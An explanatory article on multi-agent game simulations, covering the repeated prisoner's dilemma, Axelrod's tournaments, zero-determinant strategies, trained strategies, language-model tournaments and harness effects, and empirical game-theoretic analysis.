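# Multi-agent game simulations as a method for studying the behaviour of AI systems

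## What a simulated game is and what its records can show

A multi-agent game simulation is an experiment in which several computer-controlled players play a game under fixed rules, usually many times, while a program records every move and score. The players may be short hand-written programs, trained neural networks or large language models (the systems behind chatbots). Researchers have run such experiments since 1980, when the political scientist Robert Axelrod held a tournament between programs that game theorists had sent him. They are still asking much the same question, which is what agents will do when each one's result depends on what the others do. Testing an agent alone does not answer this, because a good move against one opponent can be a poor one against another.

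### Players, payoffs and the harness

The vocabulary comes from game theory, the mathematical study of such situations. An agent is the program, network or language model that chooses the moves. A strategy is a rule that determines an agent's move in every situation it can face. Tit for Tat, for instance, cooperates in the first round, then copies the opponent's previous move in each later round. A payoff is the score a player receives for an outcome.

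An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing its own strategy alone. In symbols, u(s, t) ≥ u(s′, t) for every player and every alternative strategy s′, where u(s, t) is the player's payoff when it plays s and the others play t. *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2024), a survey of ways to build game models from simulation data, uses the term regret for the most a player could gain by changing its strategy alone, which is zero for every player at an equilibrium.

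An experiment also needs a schedule that sets who plays whom. Most of the tournaments in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) had 24 players: two copies each of ten classic hand-written strategies, one model from Google and one from OpenAI. Each phase was a round robin, in which every player meets every other once, giving 24 × 23 / 2 = 276 matches. In the opening phase, 12 of these were self-play (matches between copies of the same agent) and the other 264 were cross-play (matches between different agents).

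Before each move, a language model in these tournaments received a prompt with the rules, the payoffs, the chance that the match would end and up to 20 past moves. It had to write out its reasons and then a single letter, C or D. The harness is everything around the agents, including the rules, prompts, available moves, memory and scoring. A hand-written program needs little of this, but a language model produces text and depends on the harness to turn that text into a move.

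### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Many of these experiments use the same small game. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice, and they score as follows, with the row player's score first.

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player scores more by defecting whatever the opponent does, getting 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Two players who both reason this way get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium of a single round.

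In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the same two players meet round after round, so each can respond to a defection in a later round. How much this encourages cooperation depends on what they know about when the match will end. If both know that it lasts exactly ten rounds, both defect in round ten because no round follows it. Round nine then can't influence round ten, so both defect in round nine too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* sets out this reasoning, which game theorists call backward induction. It adds that people play long matches of fixed length much as they play open-ended ones, except in the last few rounds.

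Designers usually avoid the problem by ending the match at random. After every round, the match stops with a fixed termination probability. The probability of another round, δ, is one minus the termination probability.

Now take the harshest threat available, a strategy called Grim Trigger: cooperate until the opponent defects once, then defect for good. Against it, a player who always cooperates can expect

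3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3 / (1 − δ).

A player who defects at once takes 5, and from then on can do no better than defect as well, for 1 a round:

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ / (1 − δ).

Cooperating is at least as good when the first sum is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) leaves 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, which means

δ ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 1/2.

A defection gains 2 points once and loses 2 points in every later round, so it gives no net gain if the player can expect an average of at least one later round. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran tournaments at three termination probabilities, and this condition clearly separates those at which defection gives a net gain from those at which it doesn't. The last two columns give expected totals against Grim Trigger.

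| Termination probability | Chance of another round (δ) | Expected rounds | Always cooperate | Always defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 10 | 30 | 14 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 4 | 12 | 8 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 1.33 | 4 | 5.33 |

The threat is easily strong enough at 10% and 25%, but it fails at 75%. No other threat would work there either, because an opponent cannot hold a player who always defects below 1 point a round. Milder threats work only if the game is likely to last longer. Against Tit for Tat, a player can defect once, accept a zero in the next round and then return to cooperation. Those two rounds are worth 5 + 0, compared with 3 + 3δ for cooperating, so defecting scores higher unless δ is at least 2/3. The 10% and 25% conditions also meet that requirement.

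Payne and Alloui-Cros also stopped every match at 30 rounds, a limit that about 4.7% of matches reach when the termination probability is 10%. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, backward induction needs only an upper bound that both players know of. A designer who wants an open-ended game therefore has to keep such a cap out of the players' instructions.

### Why run a game whose payoffs are known

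A simulation is still useful once the payoffs and the threshold are known, because the threshold only tells us when cooperation *can* be an equilibrium. Permanent defection by both players remains an equilibrium at every value of δ. The folk theorem implies that, when the future weighs enough, there is an equilibrium for any share of mutually cooperative rounds from none to all. *Folk Theorems for the Observable Implications of Repeated Games* (Rasmusen, 1992) extended the point from payoffs to conduct, showing that even a stricter notion of equilibrium rules out virtually nothing an observer might see over a finite stretch of an infinitely repeated game. Since every real match record covers a finite stretch, almost any record would be compatible with equilibrium alone.

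Real players also need not be at an equilibrium. The best evidence for this comes from experiments with people. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled 15 papers covering 2,415 subjects and 157,170 choices. They estimated how often people would cooperate in the opening round of a game whose threshold for δ, by the formula above, is one third. In the subjects' first match, cooperation depended little on δ, with 49% cooperating when it was about 0.1 and 62% when it was about 0.9. By the fifteenth match the figures were 20% and 81%. So cooperation shifted markedly in the direction theory predicts only after players had learned the game. In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, they had likewise found that cooperation falls to low levels with experience where no equilibrium supports it. They caution in the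 2016 survey that most people may still not cooperate even where an equilibrium does support it.

These numbers may not apply to machines. The language models in the 2025 tournaments were given only the history of the current match, so in that sense every match was their first, but their training data contains decades of writing about this game. It is hard to tell by reasoning alone which of these matters more.

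The plainest reason is that nobody has written down the strategy of a trained agent. Anyone can read Tit for Tat and calculate its score against any other written rule. A neural network's strategy exists only as millions or billions of numerical weights, and the way to learn its move in a given situation is to put it in that situation. The number of situations grows quickly with the length of the match. Each round of the prisoner's dilemma has four possible outcomes, so a player in a ten-round match could face 349,525 different histories, counting the empty one at the start. Even a three-round match has 21 possible histories, so there are 2²¹, or about two million, rules that fix a move for each history. The table above gives only the payoffs of single moves, so the payoffs of whole strategies, which are required for an equilibrium analysis, have to come from play.

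### Skill, disposition and the behaviour of the group

A match record can be evidence about an agent's skill at winning, its disposition (such as its readiness to cooperate or forgive), or the behaviour of the whole group. These are easy to confuse, and a single tournament shows how much they can differ.

In the 75% condition, Payne and Alloui-Cros entered gemini-2.5-flash from Google and gpt-4o-mini from OpenAI, both now several generations old. After each phase, strategies that had scored above average gained copies in the population, and those that had scored below average lost them. Measured by score per move, the two models were almost equally skilled, at 2.207 and 2.171, but the Google model cooperated in 2.2% of its moves and the OpenAI model in 95.7%. By the fifth phase, the Google model held 16 of the 24 places in the population, and a version of Tit for Tat that opens with a defection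 held the other 8. The OpenAI model had been extinct since the third phase.

The two models' scores are nearly tied partly because they faced different opponents. The OpenAI model played only in the first two phases, when some agents still cooperated. The Google model also played in later phases, when almost every agent defected and the typical score was 1 point a round. An agent's score in any such game depends on its opponents. For example, unconditional defection is the best strategy against opponents that ignore history, but it does very badly against Grim Triggers.

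A cooperation rate alone does not reveal a player's disposition. Two Tit for Tat players cooperate in every round, and so do two Grim Triggers, but after an opponent defects, Grim Trigger never cooperates again, while Tit for Tat resumes cooperating once the opponent does. Researchers therefore often compute a conditional cooperation profile, which gives the probability of cooperating after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. If the outcomes are listed in the order both cooperated, only the opponent defected, only the agent defected, both defected, Tit for Tat has the profile 1, 0, 1, 0 and Grim Trigger has 1, 0, 0, 0. A record can distinguish the two strategies only if somebody defects, because it holds evidence only about situations that arose in play. In the 75% condition, for example, two of the OpenAI model's four entries are blank because no recorded round followed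 a defection of its own.

### Errors that more games remove, and errors that they do not

Some of the error in a measured result is random. Language models usually choose their words partly by chance, matches end at random times, and cards and dice vary from game to game. Playing more games reduces this error, which is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of games. If an agent wins half its games in the long run, its measured win rate will typically be within about 5 percentage points of the truth after 100 independent games, and within about half a point after 10,000.

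Systematic error pushes every game in the same direction, as when a harness always gives one agent the better seat or cuts off its memory too early. If b is the size of that push and σ²/n is the random variance of an average over n games, the expected squared error is b² + σ²/n. Playing more games shrinks only the second term. Wellman and colleagues draw a similar distinction between sampling noise in payoff estimates and the error from a simulator that only approximates the situation of interest.

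The sample size depends on the question. The 2025 tournaments produced 31,949 moves by language models, which is plenty for estimating how often a model cooperates after a given outcome. But Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each condition once, so each condition provides only one observation of which strategies take over the population.

*A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogames* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,032 matches of strategy board games between language-model agents. One part of the study changed only the harness, the software through which the model played, and kept the starting set-up, seat and opponents the same. In Splendor, a game of buying cards that make later cards cheaper, Qwen3.8-Max outranked 33.3% of its opponents under one harness and 91.7% under another. All six matched set-ups favoured the same harness, but six is a small number, and Zhang and colleagues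 treat the result as a reason to replicate, not as a general law. In the main tournament, where the opponents varied as well as the harness, the same model did worse in another game, Ark Nova, with the harness that had done better in Splendor. It outranked 37.5% of its opponents with that harness and 70.8% with the other.

Whether such a gap counts as error depends on the claim. The 33.3% may be a fair estimate for Qwen3.8-Max inside that harness, but it is badly off as a claim about the model itself. Running more matches in the same harness would only make the figure look more certain. This is why Zhang and colleagues measure the model and its harness as one unit.

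Dispositions can shift in the same way. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) compared how well four language models followed banking conduct rules under five harnesses. One model was the most compliant of the four when a reviewing step checked its work (93.6% of cases correct), and the least compliant when it had to search for the rules (82.1%). The uncertainty ranges for neighbouring models overlap, so the exact ranking is uncertain, but any claim that one model is more compliant than the others should name the harness used.

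To tell the two kinds of error apart, an experimenter needs to know how much results vary between identical runs. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, used this variation as a baseline for programming tasks. They ran seven models in three harnesses, then repeated runs unchanged. On 45 hard tasks, swapping the harness changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, and so did rerunning the same harness. Much of what looks like a harness effect may therefore be chance, though not all of it, since one harness trailed its rivals by 8 to 9 points with one model and led one of them by 14 with another. A repeated game, unlike a programming task, has an opponent, and one changed move can alter every move after it. Identical runs could well vary more in such games, which makes unchanged reruns even more important.

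## Tournaments of hand-written programs, from 1980

Axelrod chose a tournament because existing research gave little help to anyone who wanted to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma well. In *The Evolution of Cooperation*, Axelrod (1984) complained that psychologists had mostly tested people new to the game, while theorists often changed its rules in ways that removed the dilemma. He wanted to see how players who understood the game would fare against each other, so he asked game theorists to send him strategies written as computer programs.

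### The first tournament

Psychologists, economists, political scientists, mathematicians and sociologists submitted fourteen programs. Axelrod added a fifteenth, Random, which cooperates or defects with equal probability. Every program played every other program, and a copy of itself, for 200 moves, with the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 given earlier. He ran the round robin five times to reduce the effect of chance on the averages, and he ranked the programs by points per match, not by matches won. Two programs that always cooperated with each other would get 600 points each, and two that always defected would get 200.

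Anatol Rapoport of the University of Toronto submitted the simplest entry, Tit for Tat, which came first with an average score of 504. The result surprised Axelrod, who pointed out that the simplest program at a recent computer chess championship had come last. Tit for Tat had already come second in a preliminary tournament. Most of the entrants had a report of that tournament, and many of them tried to improve on Tit for Tat, but none of their versions scored as well as the original.

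Johann Joss tried to improve on Tit for Tat with a program that played the same way, except that it defected 10% of the time after the opponent had cooperated. In one match against Tit for Tat, it made its first unprovoked defection on move 6. Tit for Tat defected in reply on move 7, Joss's program did the same on move 8, and they kept alternating defections. A second unprovoked defection on move 25 led both programs to defect on every remaining move. Joss's program won 241 to 236, but each would have scored 600 if both had cooperated throughout.

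Axelrod found that being "nice" separated the high-scoring programs from the low-scoring ones. He called a program nice if it was never the first to defect, leaving aside the last move or two. The top eight programs were all nice and averaged between 472 and 504 points, while the best of the others averaged 401. Nice programs scored about 600 points against each other, so their order depended on their scores against the other programs, mostly two that Axelrod called kingmakers.

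The more important kingmaker was Downing, named after the person whose idea it was based on. It kept estimating how often its opponent cooperated after Downing cooperated and after Downing defected, then chose whatever would score best against such an opponent. It started with both probabilities at one half, which describes an opponent that ignores Downing's moves, so it defected on the first two moves. Tit for Tat's replies soon shifted the estimates, and Tit for Tat finished the match with 597 points. Friedman, which played Grim Trigger, got only 207 against Downing, according to the full table of scores in Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (this is Amnon Rapoport, not the Anatol who submitted Tit for Tat).

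Axelrod then looked for programs that would have finished ahead of Tit for Tat in this tournament, and easily found three. One was Tit for Two Tats, which defects only after two defections in a row. He had sent it to all the entrants as a sample submission, so any of them could have won by entering it. Another was Look Ahead, the winner of the preliminary tournament, which used a method borrowed from chess programs. The third was a version of Downing with more optimistic starting estimates. He concluded that even experts had been "too competitive for their own good" and had underrated forgiveness, meaning a readiness to cooperate again after the opponent has defected.

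### The second tournament

Axelrod (1980), in *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, reported a second tournament that tested that conclusion. All 62 entrants had his analysis of the first tournament. He recruited many of them through magazines for users of small computers, and they ranged from a ten-year-old hobbyist to professors of physics and evolutionary biology.

He also removed the known final move. The rules gave each move a 0.00346 chance of being the last, which makes the median match 200 moves long and the average 289. In practice he drew five match lengths in advance and used them for every pair, but the entrants did not know them. The termination probability in the rules gives a δ of 0.99654, far above the thresholds needed for the threats described earlier to sustain cooperation.

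The rules allowed anyone to submit any program, including somebody else's. Only Anatol Rapoport submitted Tit for Tat, and it won again.

The programs that would have won the first tournament did badly in the second. The biologist John Maynard Smith entered Tit for Two Tats, which came 24th, and two revised versions of Downing finished in the bottom half. Axelrod attributed this to entrants drawing different lessons from the same report. Some had learned to be nice and forgiving, and others had learned that such programs might be easy to exploit.

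Tester, an exploitative program, defected on its first move to test the opponent's response. If the opponent ever defected, Tester cooperated once and played Tit for Tat from then on. Otherwise it soon began defecting on every other move. Tit for Two Tats never saw two defections in a row, so it kept cooperating and averaged 1.5 points a move in that phase, against Tester's 4. Tit for Tat avoided this by defecting on move 2. Tester lost more points against other programs than it gained from those it exploited, and came 46th. Nice programs still did better overall, making up 14 of the top 15 and only one of the bottom 15.

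Axelrod next asked what would happen if people copied the successful programs and dropped the others. He treated each program as a share of a population and updated the shares generation by generation:

new share = old share × (program's average score / population's average score).

A program's average score depends on the current shares, because it meets common opponents more often than rare ones. He could calculate that average from the table of match scores without running new matches, an early use of a payoff table as a model in its own right. Payne and Alloui-Cros later used a similar scheme with language models.

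Harrington was the only program in the top 15 that was not nice. Its share grew for about 200 generations while it scored well against weak opponents. As those disappeared, its score fell, and by generation 1,000 it had disappeared too. Tit for Tat was then the most common program and was still growing faster than any other. Axelrod also recalculated the tournament with six very different mixtures of opponents, and Tit for Tat won five and came second in the sixth. This is good evidence that its win did not depend on a few lucky pairings, but weaker evidence of how it would do against opponents nobody had submitted, because the simulation only changed how common the existing programs were.

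Based on these results, Axelrod advised players not to mind if the opponent scores more, never to defect first, to answer cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection, and to keep their strategies simple enough for others to understand. He claimed that Tit for Tat does well in a wide range of fields of opponents, partly because opponents can recognise it and see that exploiting it would not benefit them. He did not claim that it is the best strategy. No strategy is best against all opponents when the future matters enough, which is the first proposition in his book.

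### Changing the rules

Amnon Rapoport and his co-authors tested whether the first tournament's result would hold under a different format. Using the published scores, they split the 15 programs into three groups of five in all 756,756 possible ways and sent each group's winner to a final. Tit for Tat reached the final more often than any other program but won only 11% of these tournaments. An entry by Tideman and Chieruzzi, second in the original ranking, won 30%.

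The scores show that the reversal came from the last two moves. Tideman and Chieruzzi's program got 600 points against Tit for Tat, which got 595. Those are the totals when both cooperate for 198 moves and one then defects on the last two (594 + 5 + 1 against 594 + 0 + 1). Finalists were usually nice programs that had cooperated with each other almost throughout, so a trick in the last two moves was enough to decide the winner. The random ending of the second tournament removes that trick. The re-analysis shows that the ranking depends on the format, but it is only weak evidence against Tit for Tat in games whose end players cannot predict.

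Whether programs are ranked by points or by matches won matters more. Tit for Tat cannot outscore an opponent in a match, because it defects only after the opponent has. It would have come last in the first tournament if programs had been ranked by matches won. Rapoport and colleagues found almost no relation between points and matches won in that tournament (a rank correlation of −0.10), and a negative relation in a much larger one in 2004 (−0.45). A program that beats most of its opponents often does so by lowering both scores, as Joss's did.

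Axelrod's players also never made mistakes. Later researchers added noise, a small chance that a move is switched to its opposite, and Tit for Tat does badly under these conditions. Suppose two Tit for Tat players are cooperating and one defects by accident. The other copies the defection, the first copies that, and they take turns defecting, which gives each an average of 2.5 points a move instead of 3. Another accident may restore cooperation or push them into constant mutual defection. In the long run, however rare the accidents are, they spend a quarter of their time in each of the four outcomes and average (3 + 0 + 5 + 1) / 4 = 2.25 points a move, the same as two players who choose their moves by tossing a coin.

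Rarer accidents only delay the damage. When 1% of moves go wrong, one of the two players makes a mistake about once every 50 rounds, or about four times in a 200-round match. A common fix is Generous Tit for Tat, which ignores some defections at random, often about a third of them, so that retaliation set off by an accident soon ends.

The 2004 event marked the anniversary of Axelrod's work and drew 223 programs. It included noise, and each competitor could enter many programs. A team from the University of Southampton won by entering many programs that opened each match with an agreed sequence of moves so that they could recognise each other. Some were helpers, which cooperated with the team's chosen winners while the winners defected. The helpers defected against outsiders. The chosen programs took the top places, and many of the helpers finished near the bottom.

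Other entrants could not keep up because a chosen winner earns 5 points a move from a helper, while an outsider that defends itself against the helper earns about 1. If helpers made up a quarter of the field, this alone would put the winner 1 point a move ahead. By comparison, the gap between first and second place in Axelrod's first tournament was 0.02 points a move. The Southampton programs showed that ranking entrants by total points in a round robin assumes every entrant is playing for itself.

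### Strategies that tie the two scores together

In *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (2012), the computer scientist William Press and the physicist Freeman Dyson proved a basic result about the repeated prisoner's dilemma that three decades of tournaments and thousands of papers had missed. A player who remembers only the previous round can force a fixed linear relation between the two players' long-run average scores, whatever the opponent does. Press and Dyson called strategies that do this zero-determinant, after a determinant in their proof that equals zero, though a shorter argument gives the same result.

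Call the players X and Y. Over a long match, let v₁, v₂, v₃ and v₄ be the shares of rounds in which both cooperate, only Y defects, only X defects, and both defect. Let p₁, p₂, p₃ and p₄ be the probabilities that X cooperates after each of these outcomes, which is X's conditional cooperation profile. There are two ways to count how often X cooperates. One is to add the shares of rounds in which X did so, v₁ + v₂. The other is to go through the outcomes and ask how often X cooperates in the round after each, which gives p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + p₃v₃ + p₄v₄. Both counts cover the same moves except for one at each end of the match, so in a long match they agree:

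(p₁ − 1)v₁ + (p₂ − 1)v₂ + p₃v₃ + p₄v₄ = 0.

Y's strategy affects the shares, but the equation holds whatever strategy Y uses, and X alone chooses the four numbers that multiply the shares. X can therefore make the long-run average of any combination of the two players' payoffs zero, provided the probabilities this requires are between 0 and 1.

Suppose X wants its surplus over 1 point, the payoff for mutual defection, to be three times Y's. X must then hold its surplus minus three times Y's at zero. Dividing this difference by 26 makes its values small enough to use, though any divisor of 13 or more would work. Adding 1 in the rows where X has just cooperated then turns the values into probabilities.

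| Previous round | X's surplus | Y's surplus | X's minus 3 × Y's | Divided by 26 | Probability that X cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 | 2 | −4 | −2/13 | 11/13 |
| Only Y defected | −1 | 4 | −13 | −1/2 | 1/2 |
| Only X defected | 4 | −1 | 7 | 7/26 | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The result is the strategy (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0). If Y always defects, X soon stops cooperating and both average 1 point. If Y always cooperates, X cooperates in 7/11 of the rounds. Y then averages 21/11, or about 1.91, and X averages 41/11, or about 3.73. X's surplus over 1 point is 30/11, exactly three times Y's surplus of 10/11.

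Press and Dyson called this extortion. Y can raise its own score only by raising X's three times as fast, and if Y simply adjusts its strategy to score higher, it will end up cooperating fully on these terms. Y can resist only by accepting a lower score in the hope that X will change strategy. The contest therefore resembles the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can accept or leave both with nothing.

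Tit for Tat, Axelrod's winner, was also a zero-determinant strategy, though ranking the programs by points gave nobody a reason to notice. Replacing the 3 in the formula with a 1 and dividing by 5 gives (1, 0, 1, 0), which is Tit for Tat. By playing it, X forces the two players' long-run average scores to be equal.

The discovery began with a computer search, not a tournament. Press described it in *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"* (2012), a discussion on the website Edge. He was searching for pairs of one-round strategies that neither player would gain by changing, and his program kept crashing. The crashes all occurred on one plane in the space of strategies. His code assumed that a player's strategy always affects its own score, which was false on that plane. He showed Dyson, who sent back the general algebra a day later. In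 the same discussion, the mathematicians Karl Sigmund and Martin Nowak said that earlier work had already found strategies that fix the opponent's score at a chosen level, though nobody had known of the wider family.

Tournaments were unlikely to reveal extortion. A round robin compares only the programs that people submit, and it would have ranked an extortioner low. When two extortioners play each other, each is set to take three times the other's surplus. This is possible only if both surpluses are zero, so they end up defecting for good.

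*Extortion and cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2012) tested this with a tournament of 19 strategies. Extort-2, which demands twice the opponent's surplus, won many of its matches but scored poorly overall. The highest score went to a generous zero-determinant strategy, ZD-GTFT-2. It holds its own long-run shortfall below 3 points, the payoff for mutual cooperation, at twice the opponent's. It therefore never comes out ahead in the long run, but it gives the opponent a good reason to cooperate fully. A follow-up, *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013), found much the same in large evolving populations, where generous strategies replaced extortionate ones. The algebra holds against any single opponent, but finding out which strategy would do best in a population still required specifying that population and calculating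 or simulating the result.

### Programs trained for the field

A tournament with only a dozen or two entrants, often chosen by the person introducing a new strategy, is a weak test of that strategy. The code for most earlier tournaments had also been lost. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2016) addressed these problems with the Axelrod-Python library, described in *An open framework for the reproducible study of the iterated prisoner's dilemma*. The library is a free collection of strategies with software to run them against each other. At the time, it held about 135 strategies from 26 contributors, and anyone could use it to rerun the Stewart and Plotkin tournament with a few lines of code.

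A large library of strategies can also be used to train new ones. In *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017) had a computer design strategies to score well against the library. They trained most of these with an evolutionary algorithm, which kept a population of 40 candidates. In each of 500 generations, it scored the candidates against the library, kept the best 10 and replaced the rest with altered copies and mixtures of those 10. They then entered the trained strategies in a tournament of 176 strategies in total, with matches of 200 moves, and repeated it 50,000 times.

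Trained strategies took the top 11 places. The best was a table of 64 fixed replies, one for each combination of the opponent's first two moves and both players' last two. It averaged 2.955 points a move. Tit for Tat won none of the 50,000 repeats. In line with Axelrod's conclusions, the leaders never defected first, and they cooperated fully with each other. Unlike the strategies he favoured, they were ready to exploit weaker opponents. A simpler trained strategy, which remembers only one round and came tenth, has a profile of roughly 1, 0.52, 0, 0.12, compared with 1, 0, 1, 0 for Tit for Tat. It overlooks about half of an opponent's defections, but after defecting against a cooperator it defects again, while Tit for Tat would go back to cooperating.

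Winning matches again did not reliably lead to a high score. In a typical tournament, unconditional defection beat about 162 of its 175 opponents and the 64-reply table beat about 48, yet no constant defector came near the top 15 by score. Extort-2 won about 146 matches and also missed the top 15.

The winners had a large advantage because they had trained against many of the same opponents that they met in the tournament. Harper and colleagues say that the best settings depend on the pool. A tournament with noise, in which 5% of moves were flipped, gave a partial check. DBS, which people had designed to cope with accidental moves, came first, and strategies trained with noise came second and third. The 64-reply table fell out of the top 15.

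### The original code, run again

The entries to Axelrod's first tournament are lost, but those to the second survive in a single file of Fortran code. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got all 63 programs (the 62 entries and Random) to run on modern computers and connected them to the library without rewriting their logic. Axelrod published only four of the five match lengths, 63, 77, 151 and 308 moves. He also gave the average as 151, so the fifth must have been about 156.

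Some of the programs use random numbers, and Axelrod's original random draws are lost, so Knight and colleagues repeated the tournament 25,000 times. Tit for Tat had the highest average score, 2.878 points a move, and won 63% of the repeats. An entry by Otto Borufsen, which came third in 1980, averaged 2.861 and won 31%, so it might have won the original tournament with different random draws. Borufsen's program plays much like Tit for Tat, but it can break out of a run of alternating defections, and every 25 moves it checks whether the opponent seems random or hostile.

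The re-run's ranking was close to the original. Forty programs changed position, usually by one to three places. The main exception near the top was Danny Champion's entry, which dropped from second to twelfth. Its code never reset the variable that counted the opponent's cooperative moves, so a count could carry over from one match to the next. The re-run corrected this, and nobody knows whether the error affected the scores in 1980. Axelrod had also noticed that a program's results against five opponents almost determined its overall score. This was also true in the re-run, where results against the five accounted for about 96% of the variation in overall scores.

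In the re-run, the programs cooperated in 75% of their moves on average. Many entrants had read about the first tournament and written something that resembled Tit for Tat or cooperated well with it. Such a field suited Tit for Tat, and Knight and colleagues tested how much this mattered by adding every possible group of one to four newcomers from the 209 strategies in the library that had not been in the original field.

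| Newcomers added | Number of fields tried | Share won by Tit for Tat | Share won by Borufsen's program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 209 | 85% | 15% |
| 2 | 21,736 | 72% | 27% |
| 3 | 1,499,784 | 61% | 37% |
| 4 | 77,238,876 | 75% | 22% |

The shares count different fields, while the 63% above counts random repeats of one field, so the two are not directly comparable. Knight and colleagues do not explain why Tit for Tat's share falls and then recovers. Newcomers rarely won. Even when a field included four of them, original programs won about 98% of the time. Tit for Tat was very hard to displace from first place as long as Axelrod's entrants made up most of the opposition.

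Larger changes did move Tit for Tat out of first place. When Knight and colleagues added the whole Stewart and Plotkin field, ZD-GTFT-2 came first, Borufsen's program second and Tit for Tat fourth. In the full field of 272 strategies, the trained table of 64 replies came first again, although it had not been trained against many of the Fortran programs. Its success in 2017 is therefore less likely to have come only from training against its opponents. Borufsen's program was now the best of the 1980 entries, in 16th place. The leaders cooperated with each other and exploited weak strategies, and Knight and colleagues think they fit a newer set of advice better than Axelrod's. The newer advice is that players should be "a little envious", can be clever, and should adjust to how cooperative the field is.

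With only 1% noise in the original field, average cooperation fell from 75% to 65%, and several programs from the middle of the 1980 ranking moved to the top. Borufsen's program came tenth, ahead of Tit for Tat. The entrants had not known that moves might go wrong, so this is a hard test of their programs. Yet in the field of 272, which included programs trained for noisy play, the best of the original entries came fifth with 1% noise and third with 5%. Some of the elaborate entries that lost to Tit for Tat in 1980 may have been better suited to a noisy game than to the one Axelrod ran.

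## Building a game model from simulation data, from the early 2000s

About twenty years after Axelrod used his table of match scores to model a changing population, researchers studying simulated markets turned the idea into a general method called empirical game-theoretic analysis. They ran a simulator with different combinations of strategies and used the results to build an empirical game, which is a payoff table for the chosen strategies. They could then look for equilibria in the table, even when the market was too complicated to write down as a game.

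### Origins in simulated markets

Wellman and colleagues trace the first published example of this method to William Walsh's 2001 dissertation. Walsh simulated firms bidding for places in a supply chain, estimated the payoffs of different combinations of bidding strategies and looked for approximate equilibria among them. He later joined a group at IBM, and together they studied pricing and bidding games with up to twenty agents and three strategies. Their 2002 paper was the first to argue explicitly for the method.

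Much of the later work dealt with the Trading Agent Competition, a series of contests between trading programs written by research teams. In the 2003 supply chain contest, programs acting as computer manufacturers bought parts, assembled computers and sold them over a simulated year. They bought too many parts and at times cut prices ruinously. The scores showed which team had made the most money, but not whether different rules would have prevented the problem, so researchers built and solved a separate payoff table for each of several storage costs. Higher storage costs reduced the buying, but no reasonable cost was enough to stop the excess.

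A payoff table, unlike a tournament score, keeps the result for each combination of strategies separate, so it can show what a player would gain by switching as well as how the entrants rank.

### The method applied to a ten-round game

An analyst chooses a few strategies, simulates every combination of them many times and records the average payoffs in a table. The analyst solves this table, usually by finding an equilibrium, and then searches outside it for a strategy that would score higher against that solution. If the search finds one, the analyst adds it, simulates the new combinations and solves the larger table. The process stops when the search finds no worthwhile improvement or time runs out.

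In this example, two players play a prisoner's dilemma that both know will last exactly ten rounds, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The model starts with three strategies. None of them involves chance, so one match per pairing gives exact payoffs. The table shows the row player's total.

| | Against always cooperate | Against always defect | Against Tit for Tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 30 | 0 | 30 |
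| Always defect | 50 | 10 | 14 |
| Tit for Tat | 30 | 9 | 30 |

Always Defect scores 14 against Tit for Tat because it gets 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine.

Two players using the same strategy are at an equilibrium if no entry in that strategy's column is higher than the strategy's score against itself. Always defect qualifies because its 10 is higher than the other entries, 0 and 9. Tit for Tat also qualifies because its 30 ties with always cooperate and is higher than 14. Always cooperate does not, because a player who switched to always defect would get 50. The table therefore has two pure symmetric equilibria, in which both players use the same strategy and neither randomises between strategies.

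It also shows which of the two a population would move towards. Suppose a share t of the population plays Tit for Tat and the rest always defect. Tit for Tat players average 9 + 21t and the defectors average 10 + 4t, so Tit for Tat spreads if t is above 1/17.

Backward induction rules out stable full cooperation in a game of known length. Full cooperation appears stable in the table because the table lacks a strategy that plays Tit for Tat until the last round and then defects. Against Tit for Tat, that strategy gets 27 points from nine rounds of cooperation and 5 from the last round, for a total of 32. A player in the cooperative equilibrium gets 30, so that equilibrium has a regret of 2.

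The new strategy gets 28 against itself, while Tit for Tat gets 27 against it, so both players using it is an equilibrium of the larger table. But a strategy that defects one round earlier beats this one as well. If both players defect in the last k rounds, each gets 30 − 2k, and a player who starts one round sooner gets 32 − 2k. After nine such additions, the search has reproduced backward induction, and always defect is the only pure symmetric equilibrium left.

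### Regret as a test of completeness

Adding strategies can never reduce the regret of a combination, because it only gives the players more ways to improve. Apart from sampling error, the regret in a table is therefore at most the regret in the full game. For two Tit for Tat players, it was 0 with three strategies and 2 with four. It stays at 2 however many more strategies the analyst adds, because no strategy can score more than 32 against Tit for Tat. Defecting gains 2 points at once but, except in the last round, loses at least 2 points later.

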